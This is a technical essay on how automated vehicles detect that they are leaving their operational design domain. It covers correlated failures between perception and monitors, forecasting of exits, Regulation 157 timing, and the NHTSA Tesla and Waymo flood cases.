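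A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. With three, the one that disagrees with the other two is probably wrong, unless those two share the same error. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) addresses this problem with graph theory, representing a perception system as a network of modules whose outputs can be compared. It derives an upper limit on how many faulty modules these comparisons can detect. Past that limit, the outputs can be consistent with each other despite the faults.

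Whether a second sensor helps depends on the cause of the failure, so an engineer who calls a sensor "independent" has to name the failure it is supposed to be independent of. A laser sensor emits its own light in a narrow band of wavelengths, so low sun interferes with it much less than with a camera, but thick fog scatters the light that both rely on. Comparing two cameras from different manufacturers might be a very good way to find electronic faults in either one, but if both face the sun, they will probably wash out together.

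### The miss rate that matters

Many engineers would reply that nobody needs certainty. If perception seldom fails and the monitor seldom misses an exit from the domain, the two should very rarely go wrong at the same time. This is a good reply, but it is easy to miscalculate the chance that both fail together.

Suppose the invented car spends 2% of its time outside the ODD, perception is failing during 10% of that time, and the monitor misses 5% of it. If the failures and the misses are independent, the share of time with an unnoticed failure is

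0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 hours of driving, the car would be outside for 20 hours, perception would be failing for 2 of those hours, and the failure would go unnoticed for 6 minutes.

Now suppose that all the monitor's misses occur while perception is failing, because the same glare causes both. The monitor still misses 5% of the 20 hours, which is one hour, but that hour now falls entirely within the 2 hours of failure. The share of time with an unnoticed failure rises to 1 in 1,000, even though none of the three original percentages has changed.

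| Where the monitor's misses fall | Miss rate while perception is failing | Unnoticed failure in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Only where perception works | 0% | None |
| Independently of perception failures | 5% | 6 minutes |
| Only where perception is failing | 50% | 1 hour |

The correct formula multiplies the time outside the domain by the failure rate there and by the monitor's miss rate *given that perception is failing*. The overall miss rate of 5% can't replace that last figure without evidence that the monitor's misses are independent of perception failures. NHTSA's Tesla investigation suggests that dependence is plausible, since it describes cars that perceived poorly in glare or fog and failed to recognise this in time.

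Engineers who don't know how failures and misses are related can still assume the worst case. Bensalem and colleagues do something similar with their layers. If two guarantees each hold with a probability of 99%, both hold with a probability of at least 98%, however their failures are related. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) applies the same principle to a detector. It estimates a range for the detection probability in each possible state of the system, and makes each range wide enough that its chance of being wrong is at most α divided by the number of states. With 100 states and α = 5%, each range needs 99.95% confidence, and all 100 are then right with at least 95% confidence, even if their errors aren't independent. But the ranges describe detection under random noise, so they could be wrong on a road where the noise is different.

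Measuring the miss rate during perception failures takes much more data than measuring the overall miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 5%, testers need 59 independent cases without a miss. For the overall rate, these can be any 59 moments outside the ODD, but only about six of them would include a perception failure. To collect 59 failures from ordinary driving, the testers would need about 29,500 independent moments and would have to find out what was on the road in each. They could produce failures deliberately, by driving into the sun or taping over the lens, but this gives a miss rate only for the kinds of failure they thought of.

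### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers have long known that independence can't be taken for granted. In the 1980s, some hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. The expected benefit depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

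Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

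Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

One pair shows how misleading an overall failure rate can be. Program 20 failed on 936 tests, fewer than one in a thousand, so it might look like an excellent check on program 8. But program 8 failed on 323 tests, and program 20 failed on every one of them. Its failure rate was 0.09% overall and 100% when it was needed. (Each test required 241 separate results, so two programs that failed together didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer, and a comparison might still have exposed some of these failures.)

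Some of the students had independently misunderstood the mathematics in the same way. To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Programs from one university also failed jointly with programs from the other.

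Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argued more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

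### Why hard conditions create dependence

The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the formula. Let θ_A and θ_B be the failure probabilities of two components, A and B, on a particular input, and let *p*_A and *p*_B be their averages over all inputs. The probability that both fail is

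*p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other. It can be large even if the components share no parts and fail independently on any given input.

Suppose the invented car's 20 hours outside the ODD include 2 hours of strong glare. Perception fails 82% of the time in glare and 2% of the time otherwise, while the monitor misses 32% of the time in glare and 2% of the rest. Over all 20 hours, perception still fails 10% of the time and the monitor still misses 5%. Even if failures and misses are independent within each condition, they coincide for about 31 minutes in glare and less than a minute elsewhere. The total is about 32 minutes, compared with 6 if they were independent across the whole 20 hours. While perception is failing, the monitor's miss rate is about 27%.

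An engineer can see this dependence by separating glare from other conditions, but not from the two averages alone. Recall figures for condition classifiers have the same weakness, because testers usually calculate them over all images rather than only those in which the pedestrian detector failed.

### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the components fail independently. Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor.

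For the backup, they ask for the probability that it has any design fault at all, instead of the probability that it fails on a given demand. Call this *p*_B, and let *p*_A be the main system's failure probability. The argument has three steps:

1. If the backup is perfect, it never fails, so the reactor is safe whatever the main system does.
2. If the backup is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main system does.
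3. Perfection is a fact about the backup on all demands. Once we know *p*_A and *p*_B, a failure of the main system on one demand tells us nothing more about whether the backup is perfect. The probability that both fail is therefore at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

If *p*_A is 1 in 1,000 and experts put the chance of a fault in the backup at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. The same calculation would not work for a backup that fails on 1% of demands, because those might be the demands on which the main system fails.

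In practice nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and a doubt about one can be a reason to doubt the other. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for causes common to both components, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. The bound becomes *C* + *P*_A × *P*_B, where the capital letters stand for the experts' own probabilities. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which doubles the bound in the example. They also mention a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data affected an Airbus A330. That software had no separately designed backup, which shows that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise well-duplicated system.

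A learned image monitor seems unlikely to qualify as possibly perfect, because nobody can specify what it should output for every image, and testing usually reveals errors. A program that calculates the sun's height from the clock looks like a much better candidate, because someone could prove that it contains no mistakes.

But Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as never having a critical failure, so a program can match its specification exactly and still be imperfect. If the critical failure is "the car relies on its pedestrian detector while glare is blinding it", the sun calculator is certainly imperfect, because it doesn't account for reflections. If the critical failure is only "the car drives with the sun below 15 degrees", perfection is plausible, but the result then covers only low sun. The engineers can obtain the strong mathematical result for membership of a precisely stated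 ODD, but not for whether perception is working.

### Combining confidence from several monitors

Most monitors will never be perfect, so engineers may prefer to have them output a probability. Herd and colleagues point out that it may be uncertain whether a car is in rain or darkness, and that an estimate of the car's safety should include this uncertainty. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses one person in a thousand in clear conditions and one in five in low sun, and a monitor gives a 90% chance of clear conditions and a 10% chance of low sun. The expected miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.021, about 21 times the rate in clear conditions. If the monitor reported only the likelier condition, engineers would estimate the miss rate as 0.001.

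*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for combining such probabilities. The method starts with a proof that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, for example that measurement errors stay below a limit. A monitor for each assumption then estimates the probability that it currently holds, and the method combines these estimates into one confidence that the proof applies. The monitors have to be calibrated, so that an assumption holds in about 90% of the cases where its monitor outputs 0.9.

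If the proof needs two assumptions and each has a confidence of 0.9, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives 0.81. Ruchkin and colleagues treat the assumptions as conditionally independent, and warn that this may not be conservative if they share a cause of violation. The effect depends on how the proof uses the assumptions. If it needs both, and murky water always breaks both together, they hold together 90% of the time, so 0.81 is too low and errs on the safe side. The warning matters most when the proof needs only one of two redundant sensors to work. Independence then gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, but with a shared cause the true figure is still 0.90, so failure is ten times more likely than calculated.

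The team's earlier position paper uses the example of an underwater vehicle following a pipeline by sonar in murky water. A blurred sonar image can make the obstacle detector miss real obstacles, report false ones and misjudge distances at the same time. The paper therefore recommends monitoring all the assumptions about one component together.

They tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle, each with two monitors. For the car, the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the system was safe was 0.29 for one monitor, 0.24 for the other and 0.13 for the product. For the underwater vehicle, the product's gap was 0.107, hardly better than the 0.111 of the better single monitor. In its worst range of confidence values, the product still overstated the vehicle's safety by about 18 percentage points on average. Squaring the product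 removed this overconfidence but more than doubled the average gap.

Calibration also depends on which past cases engineers use to adjust each monitor. They need to know whether the assumption held in each case, so for a pedestrian detector, somebody has to go through recordings and find the people it missed. If those recordings contain no strong glare, a monitor that outputs 0.95 in strong glare might be right half the time or never.

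## How an exit is detected in time and what follows

Even a well-calibrated monitor is of little use if it detects fog only once the car is inside it. The alarm has to come early enough for the car or its driver to respond, and how hard that is depends mostly on how much warning there is before conditions change.

### How much notice an exit gives

The notice ranges from hours to none at all:

- The end of a mapped road is a fixed place. The car can find it on the map before setting out, and then only has to keep track of the remaining distance.
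- Nightfall and most storms are foreseeable. The car can calculate when the sun will reach its limit, and a weather service can forecast the storm, though much less exactly.
- A fog bank behind a bend gives a few seconds.
- Some exits come to light only afterwards, when an engineer compares the car's logs with weather records or a crash report. At the time, the car drove on as if it were still inside its ODD.

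UN Regulation No. 157 makes a similar distinction for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways. A "planned" event is one known in advance, such as reaching the junction where the driver wants to leave the motorway. The system must send the driver a takeover request early enough that the car can still stop before that point if the driver never responds. "Unplanned" events include roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings. For these, the system must send the request as soon as it detects the event, so a system that detects fog late is allowed to send the request late.

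The best response to a foreseeable exit is often not to set out. If a trip takes 25 minutes and the sun will reach its limit in 20, a driverless taxi can decline the trip. On Christmas Day 2025, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a flash-flood warning from the National Weather Service, as Small (2025) reported in *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*.

Data from other vehicles can also make some sudden exits foreseeable. The European Patent Office's *Method and system for estimation of an operational design domain boundary* (2023), a patent application, describes a car that first works out where on its route it will leave its ODD, partly from fixed features of the road. It then collects data from vehicles further along the route, checks whether conditions around them meet its own ODD, and moves the expected exit point accordingly. A car could thus learn about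 fog several kilometres ahead. The first car to reach the fog gets no such warning, and later cars depend on its sensors having recognised the fog.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

A Level 2 system can only warn its driver. If nobody responds to a Level 3 car's request to take over, or a Level 4 car has no driver, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

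Regulation 157 gives an inattentive driver at least ten seconds after the request before the manoeuvre may begin, unless there is a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car should normally slow by at most 4 metres per second every second. Since January 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second. At that speed the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop. If the mapped road is about to end, the request must come at least 524 metres before the end. This is easy because the map shows the end many kilometres in advance, and an error of a few metres in the car's position hardly matters.

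Now suppose the car first detects a fog bank 150 metres ahead. It will reach the fog in about four seconds. If it keeps its speed while it waits for the driver, it will be 211 metres inside the fog when the ten seconds are up. The car can instead start braking at once:

| Response, starting 150 metres from the fog | Speed on reaching the fog |
|---|---|
| Keep going and wait for the driver | 130 km/h |
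| Slow by 3 metres per second every second | 72 km/h |
| Slow by 4 metres per second every second | 37 km/h |
| Slow by 8 metres per second every second | Stops after 81 metres |

A car that makes a full stop on a motorway at the edge of a fog bank is a serious hazard to everyone behind it, so the second row may be the best option. If the car's sensors still work to 50 metres in the fog, and its brakes match those of the invented car in the first section, it can stop within that distance from exactly 72 km/h. It could therefore enter the fog at that speed and keep driving until the driver takes over. Regulation 157 allows this, since it lists slowing down among the ways a system can deal with conditions that shorten its detection range.

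All of this assumes that the car recognises the fog as soon as it comes into view. Each half second of delay uses up 18 of the 150 metres. If the car's monitor averages over ten seconds, as Sämann and Gross's did, the car could be some 200 metres into the fog before the average included only foggy images.

A change of conditions can also leave a car in an unsafe position even when the car is able to handle the new conditions. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a car following another on a motorway when it starts to rain. A distance that was safe under the dry-weather rules may be too short under the wet-weather ones.

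Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, and the one behind needs a second to react. On a dry road, it can slow by 6 metres per second every second and the car in front by 8. The car behind must stay at least 44 metres back to avoid a collision if the one in front brakes fully. In rain, the two figures might fall to 4 and 6, and the safe distance rises to 60 metres. A car following at 50 metres, as a German rule of thumb recommends at this speed, is then 10 metres too close. It can drop back, but that takes several seconds. The Fraunhofer researchers derive limits for how long this may take and for how much braking ability the car needs in the meantime. If the car can't meet them, it should carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre instead of continuing.

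A calculation for one car leaves out the problems that arise when many cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. One stationary taxi is a nuisance, but darkness, storms and power cuts affect a whole fleet at the same time and can leave hundreds of taxis blocking a city's streets.

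### Forecasting the exit

A monitor that only compares current conditions with the ODD raises its alarm after the car has already left it. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) describes a monitor that forecasts the ODD's attributes a few seconds ahead, for example in ten half-second steps, and warns if an exit is likely.

Write *G*ₜ for the attribute values at step *t*, *D*ₜ for all the data collected so far, and 𝒢 for the set of permitted values. The monitor calculates

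Pr(*G*ₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | *D*ₜ),

the probability that the car will be outside its ODD *k* steps from now. There are two thresholds. Above the lower one, the car gives a standard warning that it is approaching its limits. Above the higher one, it gives a critical warning and prepares to leave automated mode.

In one of the simplest forecasting models they propose, each attribute has a true level that drifts at random from step to step, and each measurement adds some random error. Take the visibility limit of 200 metres from the invented car's ODD, and suppose the monitor estimates the current visibility to within about 5 metres, the drift is about 8 metres per step and the measurement error about 10 metres (all standard deviations). Over ten steps the variances add up to 5² + 10 × 8² + 10² = 765, so the forecast has a standard deviation of about 28 metres. With thresholds of 10% and 30%, the monitor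 would behave like this:

| Estimated visibility now | Chance of being below 200 metres in five seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 260 metres | 1.5% | No warning |
| 230 metres | 14% | Standard warning |
| 210 metres | 36% | Critical warning |

This model doesn't account for trends. If visibility is 230 metres and has been falling by 6 metres per step, it will be 170 metres in five seconds at the same rate, but the model still centres its forecast on 230 and gives only a standard warning. A model that included the trend would put the chance of an exit at about 86%. The framework of Ríos Insua and colleagues allows such models. They also add a separate warning for surprises, which the car gives when a new measurement was very unlikely under the previous forecast. That would help with a fog bank, but only after the fog has affected the measurements.

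After a critical warning, the system has to choose between handing control to the driver and making an emergency stop. It estimates the driver's state from signs such as blinking and eye movements, then calculates how well the next few seconds are likely to go with and without the driver in control. If the driver would probably do better, it asks them to take over. Otherwise it stops the car. Ríos Insua and colleagues call this a fundamental dilemma of Level 3 and Level 4 driving, because the driver may be distracted when a human is most needed.

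Their simulated road consists of cells, some of which contain puddles, and the ODD forbids the car to cross a puddle at top speed. At that speed the car covers three cells per time step but detects a puddle only one cell ahead. An attentive driver needs one full step to take over and a distracted one needs three, so the car can be in the puddle before either has responded. The simulation assumes that the car never confuses one object with another. On a real road, wrong measurements can make the forecast wrong. If fog has degraded the camera's image and its software still estimates 300 metres of visibility, the monitor will forecast five more seconds of clear driving.

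The five-second forecast horizon is half of the ten seconds that Regulation 157 gives the driver. Ríos Insua and colleagues say the horizon should at least cover the driver's reaction time plus a safety margin, which for a Level 3 car on a motorway probably means looking much further ahead. Random drift makes longer forecasts less certain, so the engineers would have to accept either more false warnings or more missed exits.

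### Stopping the alarm from flickering

Conditions often hover near a limit. Suppose the invented car measures visibility once a second and gets 204, 197, 203, 196, 205 and 198 metres. With a single limit of 200 metres, it leaves or re-enters its ODD five times in five seconds. A driver can't take over in one second, and will probably learn to ignore messages that keep contradicting each other.

Engineers usually deal with this by setting separate limits for leaving and returning, a technique known in control engineering as hysteresis. The car might leave its ODD when visibility falls below 200 metres and return only when it rises above 250. In the example, it leaves at the second reading and stays out. Some service is lost as a result, because at 230 metres a car that has just come out of thicker fog has to wait, while one coming from clear air can keep driving.

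A delay also works. The car could require three low readings in a row before it reacts, and in this example it would then never react. That might be fine for readings that hover around the limit, but in real fog it adds two seconds to the response, in which the invented car travels 20 metres and a car at 130 km/h travels 72 metres. It therefore makes sense to put the long delay on the return, where the only loss is time, and to keep the delay before an exit as short as the noise in the measurements allows.

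The two warning thresholds of Ríos Insua and colleagues separate mild warnings from urgent ones rather than preventing flicker. But their system does have a strict rule against flicker. Once the car begins an emergency stop, it continues until it is stationary, even if conditions improve.

### What the rules require

Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to recognise every situation in which it must return control to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation. The regulation also requires a strategy for detecting conditions that reduce the sensors' range.

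*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. Its technical specifications require the system to recognise the conditions and limits of its ODD, anticipate exits, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches a limit. According to the current consolidated version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dated 24 March 2026, a 2026 amendment adds a separate annex of specifications for automated valet parking and changes the annex on how authorities assess vehicles. The annex on ODD limits seems unchanged.

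Neither regulation sets a maximum share of exits that a system may miss. An authority has to judge from the manufacturer's evidence whether the system recognises its limits well enough.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which belong to two different international agreements. Late changes to Regulation 185 included amendments to its fallback requirements.

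The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. Governments have six months to object under the agreement the regulation belongs to, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. Work on amendments has already begun. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a list of matters that the original texts don't address, including a taxonomy for describing ODDs. Until the UN adds one, two manufacturers could describe the same limit on rain in different terms, and an authority would have to work out whether they mean the same thing. The ISO taxonomy could fill the gap, but only if the manufacturers choose to use it.

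Draft guidance on the new rules, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers the definition of the ODD, the structure of a safety case, and the reports that a manufacturer has to file after deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In it, the manufacturer has to show, among other things, how well the car recognises exits from its ODD.

### An argument made of three claims

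Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, work through a small example of such an argument. It concerns automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. Their ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, and it rests on three others:

1. The truck correctly determines the value of each ODD attribute, such as the type of road and the amount of snow.
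2. It correctly compares these values with the ODD and so identifies an exit.
3. When it has identified an exit, it actually carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The general template that Loba and colleagues started from lacked the third claim. They added it for this example and note that its absence suggests a flaw in the template. The claim would be easy to forget, because it seems obvious that a response will follow an alarm.

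Some of these claims are much harder to support than others. The comparison is a short piece of ordinary software, and someone could prove it correct. Determining the amount of snow is a perception task, with all the difficulties described in the previous sections. Suppose a truck recognises heavy snow 95% of the time, never gets the comparison wrong, and responds properly to 99% of the exits it identifies. It then responds properly to about 94% of heavy snowfalls, and most of the failures come from not recognising the snow.

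Loba and colleagues propose tracking how often trucks in service miss snowfall. If the rate rises above a set threshold, the manufacturer has to investigate. It might then adjust the threshold, narrow the ODD or change the sensors. Loosening the threshold is reasonable if the original was stricter than safety required. Otherwise, a real problem remains but is no longer recorded.

The miss rate can't be calculated from the trucks' own logs. If roadside stations record heavy snow on 400 journeys and the trucks recognise it on 380 of them, the miss rate is 5%. Someone who looked only at the logs would find 380 snowfalls, all recognised, because the other 20 journeys look like clear weather. People can find these missed exits only afterwards, and only if they have a separate record to compare with the logs.

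A miss rate also doesn't measure how long detection takes. If a truck takes five minutes to detect each snowfall but never misses one, its miss rate is zero, yet at 80 km/h it drives nearly 7 kilometres in the snow first. The manufacturer would need to track the delay as well.

### Tesla and the conditions its cars did not recognise

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is mainly about whether the system detects an exit in time. Because FSD is a driver-assistance system, it isn't required to bring the car to a minimal risk condition when the cameras degrade. It does have a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. The alleged defect is that it fails to do this.

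According to NHTSA, Tesla introduced the detection system in mid-2021, when it began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. The company gave up radar, which works in fog and glare, and relied on software to detect when the cameras were failing. The fatal crash among the nine that NHTSA is investigating happened on 28 November 2023 and involved a Tesla running FSD. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

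The late or missing alerts described in the first section are failures of this detection system. In the further crashes in Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the warning meant to catch such lapses in perception failed too.

Tesla found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes, so it probably wouldn't have helped in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

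In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. If so, the car has less need to detect glare. A footnote on Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But NHTSA's July 2026 letter lists public statements that give a different impression. In one, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this has little reason to expect poor visibility to impair the system. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were impairing the system, or that they were responsible for intervening.

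The letter asks for the delays that a simple miss rate leaves out. For each condition that leads FSD to hand over to the driver, Tesla has to state how long it takes:

- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

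In the motorway fog described earlier, recognition, the alert and the driver's reaction would all have to fit into about four seconds.

Tesla also has to describe any conditions that the system "cannot recognize". This requirement is useful, but the company can list only the conditions it has already discovered. To find others, someone would have to compare recordings with what was on the road, and Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly.

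NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether this led the system to miss more real cases. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the data used to train and test the detection software. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

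Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, the investigation appears to be still open, without a recall.

### Waymo and the water its car detected

The third claim failed on 20 April 2026 in San Antonio, Texas, when an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026). The car's perception had worked at least well enough to identify the danger, but the car slowed down when it should have stopped.

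The car may not have left its ODD. Later that day, Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation", as the recall report calls it, to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. This suggests that the flooded road had been inside the previous scope. If so, the boundary was in the wrong place, and even a perfect ODD monitor would not have raised an alarm.

Waymo owns all 3,791 recalled cars and could change the limits for all of them on the day of the accident. It did this through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, so the new limits don't depend on a car recognising water. But they also keep cars off many dry roads, and they work only if the weather data arrives before the flood.

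In May, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded road in Atlanta during a sudden downpour and got stuck. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the National Weather Service had not yet issued any flood alert and Waymo's other internal triggers had not yet taken effect. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) quotes the company's position that the alerts are only one of its inputs. It also reports that Waymo did not answer a question about how its cars would respond to flooding from a burst water main. No weather service could warn of that, so the car would have to detect the water itself and stop.

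One Atlanta passenger told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. A minimal risk manoeuvre also relies on perception, often in the same conditions that made the manoeuvre necessary.

Waymo suspended service in six US cities after the May storms, as Semafor reported in *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). It also stopped driving on highways while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones. A second recall followed in June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists up to 3,871 affected units.

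On 18 November 2026, another storm flooded streets in San Francisco. This time Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It paused the service at about 11 in the morning, but several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The exit was foreseeable for the city as a whole, but a citywide forecast doesn't show which junction will flood first, and Waymo had kept some cars on the road until the water arrived.
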